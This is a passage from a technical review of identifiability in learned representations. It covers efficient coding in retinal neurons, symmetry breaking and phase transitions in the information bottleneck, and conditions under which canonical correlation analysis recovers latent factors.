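Kastner and colleagues also calculated how much information the seven pairs transmitted at their actual thresholds. At each of nine contrasts, the pairs averaged over 97% of the maximum. Such a high percentage is easy to reach near the critical noise, because information changes very little with the thresholds there. In the coin-flip example, with flips 40% of the time, units with no gap get within 0.2% of the maximum. Röth and colleagues doubt that experiments could detect such small differences, or that the differences would necessarily matter to evolution.

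The recorded threshold differences were also consistently smaller than the optimal ones. Kastner and colleagues suggest that the retina gives up a little information to adjust faster when the contrast changes.

Larger groups can split in steps. For three neurons with noise both before and after the threshold, Röth and colleagues found three distinct thresholds at low noise, then two, then one as noise increased. As noise decreases, the thresholds move apart continuously if later stages receive each neuron's spikes separately, but they generally jump apart if later stages receive only the total number of spikes. When they jump, identical thresholds can remain a local optimum even where different thresholds would convey more information, so an optimiser that starts with identical units and makes small changes can fail to separate them.

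### Which neuron takes the lower threshold

When the neurons are equally noisy, the two peaks have the same height. When their noise differs, the term chm raises one peak and lowers the other, so even a tiny difference determines which is the global maximum. The lower peak can remain a local maximum.

The less noisy neuron should have the lower threshold. That threshold is closer to the average signal, where the neuron has to distinguish small, common fluctuations, so noise does more damage there. Consistent with this, the recorded sensitising cells had both lower thresholds and less noise than the adapting cells across the whole range of contrasts.

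In *How inhibitory neurons increase information transmission under threshold modulation*, Hsu, Kastner and colleagues (2021) separated fast noise from slower variation in each cell's threshold. Their fits put the fast noise at a similar level in adapting and sensitising cells, and attributed the extra noise of adapting cells to the varying threshold. Injecting current into amacrine cells, which inhibit other cells in the retina, shifted the thresholds of nearby adapting cells more than those of sensitising cells. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the same inhibition both raises the adapting cells' thresholds and makes them vary. If so, the high threshold and the extra noise have a common cause, and a difference in noise need not have come first and determined the cells' roles.

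Adding threshold variation to the model also made the predicted threshold differences match the measured ones, but only when Hsu and colleagues let some pairs occupy the lower of the two peaks. A real circuit, like a trained network, may therefore be at a local optimum rather than the global one.

### A tie between ON and OFF cells

The two optima for equally noisy neurons form a single orbit, since swapping the neurons turns one into the other. Gjorgjieva, Meister and Sompolinsky (2019), in *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles*, found a different kind of tie. In their model, an ON cell is silent below its threshold and an OFF cell is silent above it. Otherwise, each cell fires a random number of spikes with a fixed average. The model limits each cell's maximal firing rate, not its average rate over all signals. They proved that every mixture of ON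 and OFF cells carries the same information when its thresholds are optimal.

Suppose two cells each fire at least one spike in half of the time windows in which they are active. If both are ON cells, the most informative arrangement has one active for the top third of signals and the other for the top half. If one is an ON cell and the other an OFF cell, the most informative arrangement has the ON cell active for the top third and the OFF cell for the bottom third. Both arrangements carry log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits. They are not relabellings of each other, because the two ON cells sometimes spike in the same window, while the ON and OFF cells never do.

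The proof considers one cell at a time. Start with the ON cell that is active for the top third. If it spikes, the signal must be in that third. This already determines whether the other cell is active, so the other cell's spikes add nothing. If the first cell is silent, which happens in five windows out of six, the second cell can still add up to 0.322 bits, and this maximum is the same for an ON cell as for an OFF cell. The first cell contributes 0.317 bits by itself, so the total is 0.317 + (5/6) × 0.322 ≈ 0.585 bits either way. Repeating the argument for N cells gives

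I = log₂(1 + N(1 − q)q^(q/(1 − q)))

where q is the probability that an active cell happens to produce no spikes. The number of ON cells does not appear in the formula. Six cells, for example, allow seven mixtures, from all ON to all OFF. Reversing the direction of the signal exchanges ON with OFF and pairs up some of these mixtures, but the optima still fall into at least four orbits. The proof assumes that no signal activates both ON and OFF cells. Simulations with up to ten cells supported this assumption.

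*Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli* (Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva, 2023) extended the result to other kinds of spiking noise, to response curves with more than one step and to cells with different maximal rates. Cells with different maximal rates are not interchangeable, yet redistributing the thresholds among them still leaves the maximum information unchanged. A difference in reliability determines which neuron takes which threshold in the salamander model, where noise blurs the response around the threshold, but not in this model, where noise affects only the spikes of active cells.

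A second criterion, such as the number of spikes used, can break the tie. In the two-cell example, the ON–OFF pair uses 20% fewer spikes than the two ON cells. In a large population with little noise, Gjorgjieva and colleagues found that an even mixture needs half as many spikes as a population of one type. When they minimised the error of a linear estimate of the signal instead of maximising mutual information, the best mixture depended on the noise and on the shape of the signal's distribution.

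Röth and colleagues describe a similar case in the mouse's auditory nerve. Their model of two types of fibre had two equally informative pairs of thresholds, one of which required about 20% more firing than the other. The thresholds estimated from recordings were close to the pair that required less firing, and they gave about 99% of the maximum information.

### Retinas and trained encoders

The salamander results make it plausible that neurons with the same objective can take on different roles, and that noise determines whether they do. They are weaker evidence about what an encoder will learn in training, because the recordings come from established cell types, not from repeated training runs with different starting points. They therefore do not show how often training would reach each of several equally good solutions.

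One also cannot safely infer the objective from the responses, because a response that looks inefficient under one assumption about noise may be optimal under another. Brinkman, Weber and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise*, compared model circuits with the same overall signal-to-noise ratio. The optimal response curve was shallow when noise entered before it and steep when noise entered after it.

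The retinal models also leave out the hardest part of identifiability, which is determining what feature the neurons represent. Kastner and colleagues measured the visual feature beforehand and supplied it to their two-neuron model as a single number. Even when the feature is given, the optimum may not recover the signal's scale. In the model of Gjorgjieva and colleagues, information depends only on the share of signals on each side of a threshold, so replacing the signal x with x³ would change neither the maximum nor the responses that achieve it.

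Richer models reintroduce the choice of features, which allows more possible solutions. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, warn that optimising a nonlinear model with many parameters may give several solutions, none of which matches the real retina. They also describe a deep network that reproduced how ganglion cells respond when a flash is missing from a regular sequence. Researchers inferred from the network's components that the response came from bipolar cells with different timing converging on one ganglion cell, but later work found that the crucial component was an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use.

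## Clusters found by the information bottleneck

The retinal models take the relevant feature as given. The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, instead defines what is relevant through a third variable. It compresses data V into a label H while keeping information about a variable E. If V is a patient's test results and E is the later course of the illness, for example, the labels group together results with similar prospects. The encoder is a table of probabilities P(h|v), and the best encoder minimises

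I(V;H) − β I(H;E)

The first term penalises the information that the label carries about the data. The second rewards information about E, and β is the number of bits about V worth accepting to gain one bit about E.

### From no clusters to several

Suppose V records two independent fair bits each morning: whether the air pressure is high or low, and whether the wind is northerly or southerly. E also consists of two bits, whether the next day is dry and whether it is warm. Pressure predicts dryness correctly 90% of the time, and wind predicts warmth correctly 75% of the time. The encoder has four labels, enough to record both bits of V.

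The label depends on E only through V, so it cannot carry more information about E than about V. When β is 1 or less, the objective therefore cannot fall below zero, and an encoder that ignores V already reaches zero. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) gives β > 1 as a necessary condition for learning anything. In the weather example, β must be higher still, and the encoder starts to learn about pressure at a much lower β than it does about wind.

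| β | How often the best label matches the pressure | How often it matches the wind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 88% |

A match rate of 50% is chance level. At β = 1.5, all four labels are equally likely in every weather condition. For β between 1.56 and 4, the labels form two pairs, one for high pressure and one for low, and the two labels within a pair are interchangeable. Above β = 4, each pair splits according to the wind.

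Suppose the label matches the pressure with probability (1 + m)/2, where m is small. The label then carries about m²/(2 ln 2) bits about V and 0.64m²/(2 ln 2) bits about E, where 0.64 is the square of 0.8, the correlation between pressure and dryness. The objective is therefore about (1 − 0.64β)m²/(2 ln 2), so a slight dependence on pressure makes it worse when β is below the first threshold, 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56. Above this threshold, a slight dependence improves the objective, and the uninformative solution is no longer stable. The same calculation for wind and warmth, which have a correlation of 0.5, gives a second threshold of 1/0.25 = 4.

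Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, derive the general condition. A solution is stable as long as

β ≤ 1/ρ²

Here ρ is the largest correlation between any function of V and any function of E among cases with the same label. When all the variables are discrete, ρ can be computed directly. Each label h has a matrix with entries P(v,e|h)/√(P(v|h)P(e|h)), and ρ is the largest second singular value of these matrices over all labels. In the weather example, days with the same label have almost the same pressure by the time β reaches 4, so pressure and dryness are hardly correlated among those days, and the largest remaining correlation comes from wind. Each split therefore adds the strongest relation between V and E that the labels do not yet capture.

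Wu and Fischer tested this on images of four handwritten digits, after replacing some of the correct labels with wrong ones. Their method predicted three splits. Networks trained at different values of β learned the digits in order of how reliable their labels were, most reliable first. The networks began to recognise a new digit close to each of the first two predicted values, but learned the last digit earlier than predicted. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the labels wrong, the method predicted nine splits. It located the start of learning quite accurately but seemed to miss some later changes. Wu and Fischer suggest that the mismatches arise because the networks optimise only an approximation to the true objective.

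### How identical labels separate

Permuting the labels does not change the objective, so if one label separates from the rest, any other could have done so instead. *Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcations of the Information Bottleneck and Related Problems* (Parker and Dimitrov, 2022) studies what this symmetry implies for the splits.

They also describe a second symmetry, specific to this objective. An encoder that ignores the data scores zero whether it uses two labels equally often or uses one of them 90% of the time. The same freedom remains after learning begins, because an encoder can replace one label with two synonyms and choose between them at random in any proportion. The objective is therefore completely flat in some directions at every β, so a program can't find splits just by checking where it becomes flat. Parker and Dimitrov show how to separate these permanent flat directions from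 the new ones that appear at a split.

Their main theorem concerns a group of M identical labels that loses stability. For every way of dividing M into two parts, m and n, a new solution branches off in which m labels behave in one way and n in another. If t measures how far the labels have moved apart and β_c is the critical value, then near the split

β ≈ β_c + ½ct²

for some constant c. Plotted against β, the old solution and the two arms of this parabola look like a pitchfork, hence the name *pitchfork bifurcation*. With two labels, the symmetry under swapping rules out a term proportional to t, just as it ruled out odd powers in the model of two neurons. For uneven divisions no such swap exists, and the theorem relies on a calculation in which the corresponding terms cancel.

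The sign of c determines whether the change is sudden. If c is positive, the new solutions exist only above β_c and the labels move apart gradually, as in the weather example. If c is negative, the new branch extends towards lower β and is unstable. Once β passes β_c, no stable solution remains near the old one, so the encoder jumps to a distant one. Parker and Dimitrov give a formula for c in terms of the third and fourth derivatives of the objective.

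Parker and Gedeon (2004), in *Bifurcation structure of a class of SN-invariant constrained optimization problems*, followed the splits numerically for a closely related objective, which rewards randomness in the choice of label instead of penalising I(V;H). They used 52 stimuli and 52 neural responses that fell into four natural groups. They raised β in small steps and started each search from the previous solution plus a small random disturbance. The four labels began identical and separated one at a time until each stood for one group. The theory also allows four labels to split into two pairs, and neither paper explains why this did not happen.

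For the same data and objective, Parker and Dimitrov found a sudden split at β ≈ 1.0387, although the new solutions exist from about β = 1.0375. When two stable solutions coexist like this, which one a program finds can depend on whether it is raising or lowering β.

Agmon's findings in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) overlap with this classification for gradual changes but differ for sudden ones, which Agmon attributes to the optimum switching between separate sets of clusters. Relatedly, the stability condition compares a solution only with its close neighbours, so a very different encoder may already score better.

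### Symmetry of the labels and symmetry of the data

Breaking the symmetry of the labels is harmless, as it was for recoded bits and for two equally noisy neurons. If label 1 means high pressure in one training run and low pressure in another, a user can rename the labels. But averaging the encoders over all relabellings would erase the information the labels carry, just as pooling all four optima erased the dependence among three bits.

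A transformation s of V and E is a *symmetry of the data* if P(sv,se) = P(v,e) for all v and e. An encoder respects this symmetry if transforming the data only permutes the cluster labels. If the encoder does not respect it, the clusters depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent parts of the data, and renaming the labels does not remove this dependence.

*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a fourfold symmetry. V is one of four equally likely positions on a ring, numbered 0 to 3. E is V's own position or the position one or two steps further round, each with probability 1/3. A quarter turn of the ring moves V and E together and leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose the encoder may use only two labels and β is very large, so only information about E matters.

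The symmetric choice groups opposite positions, {0,2} and {1,3}, since a quarter turn then only swaps the two labels. The alternative gives one position its own label. Gordon and colleagues compare these groupings by the average uncertainty about E that remains once the label is known, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), so lower is better.

| Groups | Remaining uncertainty about E (nats) | Information about E (bits) |
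|---|---|---|
| {0,1,2,3} | 1.3863 | 0 |
| {0,2} and {1,3} | 1.3296 | 0.082 |
| {0} and {1,2,3} | 1.3013 | 0.123 |
| each position alone | 1.0986 | 0.415 |

The asymmetric encoder scores better, 1.3013 against 1.3296 (lower is better), and keeps 50% more information. Each position of V rules out exactly one value of E, the one a step behind it. A label for a single position therefore excludes one value of E completely, while a label for a pair only makes two values less likely. Grouping neighbours, {0,1} and {2,3}, scores the same as grouping opposites.

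Nothing in the data distinguishes position 0 from the others, so the grouping {1} and {0,2,3} would do equally well, as would those that single out position 2 or 3. Each of these four groupings has two labellings, which makes eight optimal encoders. If training were equally likely to reach any of them, two runs would single out the same position only one time in four. When they singled out different positions, their labels would share only 0.12 of the 0.81 bits that each carries about V. An analyst who saw a single run might conclude that one position was special, when the encoder had singled it out only because it had too few labels. Gordon and colleagues found numerically that the asymmetry persists at lower β, down to the first transition.

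The ring also shows that an encoder can be stable without being optimal. The largest correlation between a function of V and a function of E is 1/3, so the uninformative encoder remains stable up to β = 9. But with four labels, copying V requires 2 bits and gives 0.415 bits about E, so it is better than ignoring V once β exceeds about 4.8. A search that makes only small changes can therefore remain at the uninformative encoder when β is between about 4.8 and 9, even though copying V is better.

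### Enough labels for the symmetry

With four labels, the best encoder for the ring at large β gives each position its own label. A quarter turn then only permutes the labels, so the encoder respects the symmetry. Gordon and colleagues prove a general version of this for β between the first and second transitions. They assume that there are enough labels that adding another would not improve the objective, that the first transition is gradual, and that no two transitions coincide unless the symmetry causes them to.

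The objective is a sum of one term per label, and the labels affect one another only because their probabilities must add up to 1 for each input. Just above the first transition, each label's term has several equally good minima, and the symmetry of the data maps these minima onto one another. With enough labels, the encoder can place one at each minimum. The probabilities then add up to 1, every term is as low as it can be, and applying the symmetry only permutes the labels. With fewer labels, the encoder may have to leave out some minima, which breaks the symmetry. Gordon and colleagues conjecture that the result extends beyond the second transition, except in contrived cases. They advise adding labels until the objective stops improving.

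Gordon and colleagues also show that the optimum can recover a quantity physicists already consider fundamental. In the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, each site of a grid has a spin that points up or down. They let V be one block of the grid and E a distant region, with a wide buffer between them. Short-range correlations die out across the buffer, so E depends on V almost entirely through the quantity whose correlations reach farthest. The *renormalization group*, the physics of scale, precisely defines this "most relevant" quantity, which in the Ising model is the magnetisation.

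Gordon and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently wide buffer, the best encoder depends on the block only through this quantity. If r is the magnetisation at the edge of the block, suitably scaled, and the label takes the values +1 and −1, then near the first transition

P(h|r) = e^(hmr) / (e^(mr) + e^(−mr))

where m is zero up to the critical β and then grows as the square root of the excess. Flipping every spin turns r into −r and swaps the two labels, so the encoder respects the symmetry of the magnet.

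On a small cylinder with a circumference of three sites, the theory predicted a critical β of 146.34458, and a numerical search located it between 146.33999 and 146.34999. The value is high because it equals 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the block and the distant region, and the buffer leaves ρ at only about 0.08. The encoders also closely matched the predicted formula.

This is identification in the strong sense, since the label follows a quantity that physicists had defined independently of the bottleneck. The identification depends on the choice of E, and the distant region is a good choice because the aim is to find what matters at long range. If E were a neighbouring site, short-range correlations would also count as relevant, and the argument that singles out the magnetisation would no longer apply.

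### When any grouping of classes is optimal

The choice of E creates a different problem in ordinary classification. Suppose V is a photograph, E is its class, and each photograph belongs to exactly one class. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that any hard grouping of the classes is then optimal at its level of compression.

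If the label is a function of the class, both the photograph and the class determine it. The label's mutual information with each therefore equals its entropy, so I(V;H) = I(H;E). Since I(H;E) can never exceed I(V;H), no encoder with the same compression can retain more information about the class.

Kolchinsky and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of border collies, golden retrievers, teapots and coffeepots. If the four classes are equally common, a label that separates dogs from pots carries 1 bit about the photograph and 1 bit about the class, and so does a label that groups collies with teapots and retrievers with coffeepots. The information bottleneck compares photographs only by what they imply about the class, and a collie's class is as different from a retriever's as from a teapot's. Permuting the four classes is therefore a symmetry of the data, but any grouping into two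 clusters is changed by some of the permutations.

Some optimal encoders do not group classes. One of them outputs the correct class with some probability and otherwise outputs the same label for every photograph. Adjusting that probability produces every level of compression between no information and the full class, and the encoder is optimal at each level.

Varying β does not help either, because all the splits happen at β = 1. Below that value the best encoder ignores the photograph, and above it the best encoder reports the class exactly. At β = 1, every encoder with I(V;H) = I(H;E) ties for best. To reach intermediate amounts of information, Kolchinsky and colleagues penalise the square of I(V;H) instead. This determines how much information the label keeps, but not which classes it groups together.

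One network, trained with the squared penalty on images of the ten handwritten digits, put 1 in a cluster of its own, 7 in another and the remaining eight digits in a third. Other runs with the same setting grouped the digits differently. The digits are about equally common, so singling out any of the 45 possible pairs would score almost the same. The first grouping is therefore not evidence that 1 and 7 are especially distinctive.

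Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the problem persists approximately when the class is nearly a function of the image. Larger departures from a function can break the tie if they reflect real similarities. If E were the answer of a human observer who often mistook collies for retrievers but never for teapots, grouping the two dogs would lose less information than grouping a collie with a teapot. This preference for natural groups would come from the observer's mistakes, which exact class names leave out.

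## Correlated features of two views: canonical correlation analysis

In the weather example, the information bottleneck's splits depended on the correlations between pressure and dryness (0.8) and between wind and warmth (0.5). *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) uses correlation as its objective, finding features of two views that are as strongly correlated with each other as possible. Unlike mutual information, correlation can be higher for a factor p than for p³, and under some assumptions this is enough to recover the latent factors up to an affine map.

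Hotelling introduced linear canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, recount one of his examples, in which each schoolchild had scores for speed and power in both reading and arithmetic. Linear CCA finds a weighted sum of the reading scores and a weighted sum of the arithmetic scores that are as correlated with each other as possible. It then finds the most correlated second pair of sums among those uncorrelated with the first pair. Hotelling concluded that reading and arithmetic have one mental factor in common.

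Canonical correlation analysis first whitens each view, then computes the matrix M of correlations between the whitened variables of one view and those of the other. The singular value decomposition of M gives a rotation of each view after which every variable is correlated only with its partner in the other view. The correlations between partners, ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, are the *canonical correlations*.

Nonlinear CCA replaces the weighted sums with arbitrary functions, usually neural networks. With d features per view, it maximises

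E[f₁(x)g₁(y)] + … + E[f_d(x)g_d(y)]

where the features f of view x are white and so are the features g of view y. Whitening is essential. Han and colleagues point out that without a fixed scale the objective has no maximum, because doubling every feature quadruples the covariance. And if features of the same view could be correlated, all of them could simply copy the best one.

### Ordered pairs of functions

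Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Dependence Induced Representations*, start from a decomposition of the dependence between two discrete variables:

P(x,y)/(P(x)P(y)) − 1 = σ₁f₁(x)g₁(y) + σ₂f₂(x)g₂(y) + …

The left side is zero everywhere if X and Y are independent. On the right, the functions fᵢ are white, as are the functions gᵢ, and the numbers σᵢ are positive and in descending order. The fᵢ and gᵢ are called the *maximal correlation functions*. The first pair, f₁ and g₁, has correlation σ₁, the highest that any function of X can have with any function of Y. The second pair has the highest correlation among functions uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on.

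For the weather, let p, w, a and t stand for pressure, wind, dryness and warmth, each coded as +1 or −1. Pressure and dryness are independent of wind and warmth, so the decomposition is

(1 + 0.8pa)(1 + 0.5wt) − 1 = 0.8pa + 0.5wt + 0.4(pw)(at)

The three pairs are pressure with dryness, wind with warmth, and the product pw with the product at. The product pw is +1 when high pressure occurs with a southerly wind or low pressure with a northerly one. There is no fourth pair, because every function of the four weather conditions is a constant plus a combination of p, w and pw.

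Xu and Zheng prove that the complete set of functions fᵢ(X) contains all the information in X about Y and nothing more. One could compute these functions from any other summary of X that is sufficient for predicting Y. Adding unrelated detail to X, such as the day's newspaper headline, would not change their values.

If the correlations all differ, each pair is unique except that both of its functions can change sign together. Pairs with equal correlations can also be rotated together. For example, if wind predicted warmth as reliably as pressure predicts dryness, both correlations would be 0.8, and (p + w)/√2 would also have a correlation of 0.8 with (a + t)/√2. The same would hold for any other rotation of p and w paired with the same rotation of a and t.

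### The rotation left by a summed objective

The usual training objective is the sum of the correlations, which stays the same when both views are rotated together, even if the correlations differ. In the weather example, the correlations for features p and w sum to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Rotating both views by 45° gives (p + w)/√2 and (p − w)/√2 in the first view, and each has a correlation of 0.65 with its partner. The total is still 1.3, as it is at every other angle. Han and colleagues use a version that sums the singular values of the full correlation matrix, which stays the same even when each view is rotated separately.

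Such a rotation makes single features unreliable to interpret. The feature (p + w)/√2 is positive on southerly days with high pressure, negative on northerly days with low pressure, and zero on all others. An analyst might call it a "fine weather" feature and think the network had discovered a natural category. A second training run could reach the same score at a different angle and lead to a different interpretation. Setting the feature to zero to test its effect would disturb the information about both pressure and wind. The problem grows with the number of factors. If a random rotation mixes ten independent factors, each feature shares on average only a tenth of its variance with any given factor.

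One remedy is to undo the rotation after training. Karakasis and Saad describe how a singular value decomposition of the correlations between the two trained sets of features restores the order. For a rotation of 45°, the correlation matrix has 0.65 on the diagonal and 0.15 elsewhere. Its singular values are 0.8 and 0.5, and the corresponding rotations turn the features back into pressure and wind.

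The other remedy is to build the order into training. *Neural Feature Learning in Function Space* (Xu and Zheng, 2023) proposes a *nesting* technique for decomposing dependence in this way with ordinary neural networks. A simple nested objective adds the score of the first feature alone, the score of the first two together, and so on up to the full set. In the weather example, pressure followed by wind scores 0.8 + 1.3 = 2.1, while the features at 45° score only 0.65 + 1.3 = 1.95.

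For every k, the score of the first k features is at most the sum of the k largest correlations. The maximal correlation functions, taken in order, reach all of these limits at once, so every optimum must too. The first feature must therefore be f₁ up to sign, and the first two must span f₁ and f₂. Since the features are uncorrelated, the second must be f₂ up to sign. Functions with equal correlations can still be rotated among themselves, because their order is arbitrary.

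Even a fixed order is an order by correlation. Whether f₁ and f₂ are latent factors depends on how the data arose.

### Powers of a correlation

Suppose s is a latent factor in the first view and s′ is its counterpart in the second, such as an object's position in two neighbouring video frames. Let s and s′ be jointly Gaussian with correlation r, each with mean zero and unit variance. Given s, s′ is Gaussian with mean rs and variance 1 − r².

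The maximal correlation functions of such a pair are the *Hermite polynomials*. The first three, scaled to unit variance, are

h₁(s) = s,  h₂(s) = (s² − 1)/√2,  h₃(s) = (s³ − 3s)/√6

They have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another, and any function of s with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. A single formula generates them all:

exp(ts − t²/2) = 1 + t h₁(s) + t² h₂(s)/√2! + t³ h₃(s)/√3! + …

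Now write the same formula for s′ and average it over the values s′ can take when s is known:

E[exp(ts′ − t²/2) | s] = exp(trs − t²r²/2)

The right side is the original formula with tr in place of t. Matching the coefficients of tᵏ gives E[hₖ(s′) | s] = rᵏhₖ(s). The correlation between hₖ(s) and hₖ(s′) is therefore rᵏ, and polynomials of different degree are uncorrelated across the views. With r = 0.9, the factor has a correlation of 0.9, its square 0.81 and its cubic polynomial 0.729.

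If there are several independent factors, products of these polynomials are also correlated features. The product of the degree-j polynomial of s₁ and the degree-k polynomial of s₂ has correlation r₁ʲr₂ᵏ with its counterpart in the other view.

Every feature is a weighted sum of these polynomials and products. Because the d features are white, their squared weights add up to d in total and to at most 1 for any one polynomial. The score is therefore highest when the d polynomials with the largest correlations receive all the weight, whatever their degree. The factors themselves have correlations r₁ ≥ … ≥ r_d, and nothing of higher degree can exceed r₁². If

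r_d > r₁²

then the d largest correlations belong to the d factors, and every optimal feature is linear in them.

This theorem, due to Han and colleagues, covers latent factors that are jointly Gaussian across the two views and whose canonical correlations, now written r₁, …, r_d, all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Each view must determine its own latent factors, but the two views can be of different kinds, such as an image and a sound. The encoders must be flexible enough and have as many features as there are factors. Every optimum then equals the whitened factors after a rotation or reflection in each view, so all optima form a single orbit.

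If each factor is correlated only with its counterpart in the other view and the correlations all differ, ordering the features by correlation also recovers the individual factors up to sign. Otherwise, the ordered features can still be mixtures, because the most strongly correlated direction may combine several factors.

Han and colleagues also sketch proofs for Poisson, gamma, negative binomial and hypergeometric factors. Each distribution has its own family of polynomials, whose first member is again the standardised factor. The condition is that the correlations of these first members exceed all the others.

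### Two factors, two features

The table gives the correlations of all polynomials of degree one and two, and of one cubic, in two cases. Both cases have two factors and an encoder with two features.

| Function in each view | r₁ = 0.9, r₂ = 0.85 | r₁ = 0.9, r₂ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s₂ | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| (s₁² − 1)/√2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| s₁s₂ | 0.765 | 0.63 |
| (s₁³ − 3s₁)/√6 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
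| (s₂² − 1)/√2 | 0.7225 | 0.49 |

In the first case, the two largest values belong to s₁ and s₂. The optimum contains both factors, up to a rotation, and scores 1.75.

In the second case, the quadratic function of s₁ has a higher correlation than s₂. The optimum therefore keeps s₁ and its square, scoring 1.71, against 1.6 for the two true factors. If s₁ is an object's position and s₂ its brightness, the features contain the object's position and its distance from the centre, but not its brightness. Whitening does not prevent this, because s₁ and (s₁² − 1)/√2 are uncorrelated even though s₁ determines the other. Requiring the features to be jointly Gaussian, as LeJEPA does approximately, would rule this solution out.

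Adding more features can bring back the lost factor. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.7, s₂ enters as the fourth feature, after the quadratic and cubic functions of s₁. Han and colleagues work through a harder case, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, where s₂ enters only as the seventh. The representation then also contains polynomials of s₁ up to degree six, and a free rotation can mix all seven features.

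The condition restricts how far apart the correlations are, rather than how strong they are. If the largest is 0.5, the smallest needs to exceed only 0.25, but if the largest is 0.99, the smallest must exceed 0.98. Making two views more alike can therefore make recovery harder, unless all the factors become more alike to a similar degree.

Under the Gaussian assumption, a user can partly check the result after training. At the optimum, the largest canonical correlation belongs to a linear function of the factors, and no nonlinear polynomial has a correlation greater than the square of that value. If the smallest correlation among the learned features is greater than the square of the largest, all the features are linear in the factors. In the failed example, the correlations would be 0.9 and 0.81, so the features would fail the check because 0.81 equals 0.9 squared. The check cannot show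 that the encoder has found every factor, since the user may have asked for too few features.

### Experiments with known factors

Han and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with ten latent factors. Two different neural networks generated the two views from the factors, and the encoders received only the views. In the Gaussian case the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, which satisfies the condition because 0.3 exceeds 0.25. After training, they measured how much of the factors' variance a linear function of the features could explain (R²). Rotating the features does not change R², so a high value supports affine recovery but not a match between individual features and individual factors.

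DeepCCA, which trains one network per view on the CCA objective, reached 98% to 99% for all five distributions. So did W-MSE, which whitens the features and minimises the squared distance between the views. This agreement is expected because the two methods have the same optima. For white features, the squared distance equals 2d minus twice the sum of the correlations.

The hypergeometric result is hard to attribute to the theorem. Each factor in that case is a single bit whose correlation with its counterpart is −1/(N − 1), where N is a population size drawn at random from numbers up to 20. If each factor kept the same N throughout training, ten factors would rarely meet the condition, even ignoring the signs of the correlations.

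The second test used 3DIdent, a set of rendered images of an object whose position, rotation and lighting vary. Seven factors varied in this test, and the second view was in greyscale. Because the image set is fixed, Han and colleagues drew pairs of latent values and used the images whose factors were closest to those values. DeepCCA still reached about 98%.

| Method | How it whitens features | R², ten Gaussian factors (first view) | R², 3DIdent (first view) |
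|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCCA | directly | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| W-MSE | directly | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Barlow Twins | indirectly, through a penalty | 79.4% | 85.2% |
| VICReg | indirectly, through penalties | 14.5% | 22.3% |

Barlow Twins and VICReg are widely used self-supervised methods that discourage redundant features without whitening them exactly. The table only partly supports Han and colleagues' view that their theory explains the success of such methods. Barlow Twins recovered much of the factors' variance but missed at least one direction almost entirely, and VICReg recovered little even though it penalises both low variance and correlation between features. The theorem applies to exactly whitened optima, and these results give little reason to extend it to approximately whitened ones.

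The clearest evidence for the theorem comes from Han and colleagues, who varied the ratio r_d/r₁². Below 1, where the theorem's condition fails, at least one direction in the space of factors was poorly recovered. Above 1, the error in the worst direction fell rapidly towards zero.

They also tested uniqueness by training one pair of encoders on the observations and another on the latent factors. Over five random seeds, the two solutions stayed close up to a rotation, and their canonical correlations differed by less than 0.01. In a version with two factors, plots of the learned features showed both factors varying smoothly along perpendicular directions that were not aligned with the feature axes.

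Recovery was good with 2, 10 and 20 factors and gradually worsened with 30 and 40. The theorem places no limit on the number of factors, so the decline probably reflects the difficulty of training or estimation.

With 13 features for ten factors, R² remained at about 99%. In the Gaussian case, the three extra features should be quadratic functions of the most strongly correlated factors, and a rotation can mix these functions into all 13 features. A linear function of the features can still recover the factors, but an individual feature may no longer be linear in the factors.

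With seven features for ten factors, the optimum should contain the seven most strongly correlated directions. Han and colleagues recovered only about four of the canonical directions accurately. If the correlations were spaced as in the main Gaussian experiment, neighbouring correlations differed by only about 0.02, which would make it hard to tell which directions to keep.

### Perfect correlation on a finite sample

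The theorem assumes that the encoders maximise the true correlations, but training maximises those of a sample. Karakasis and Saad show that the sample correlations can all be 1 even if the views are unrelated. For any N training pairs and any list of N white feature values, a sufficiently flexible network can assign these values to the first view's samples, and a second network can assign the same values to the paired samples of the second view.

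This is the normal outcome for *kernel CCA*, an older nonlinear method that builds its functions from similarities between samples. With the popular Gaussian kernel and no penalty on complicated functions, every correlation equals 1 for any training set of more than two distinct samples per view. Karakasis and Saad therefore consider a reported correlation informative only when compared with the correlation the same settings would give for unrelated views.

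Deep CCA faces the same problem. It usually adds a small constant to the variances of the features, which stabilises the calculation but does not limit the functions that the networks can compute. Requiring each encoder to retain enough information to reconstruct its view excludes solutions that give many samples the same value. But with flexible enough decoders, any list of distinct white values still allows perfect reconstruction of the training samples and perfect correlation.

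Han and colleagues prove that the learned features converge to the true optimum as the sample grows, if sample covariances approach the true ones uniformly over all the encoders considered. This condition rules out encoders that can memorise the sample. In their experiments with ten factors, R² passed 90% at roughly 400,000 training pairs. The results of about 99% came from drawing 1,024 new pairs at each of 100,000 steps, or about 100 million pairs in total.

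### Content that both views share exactly

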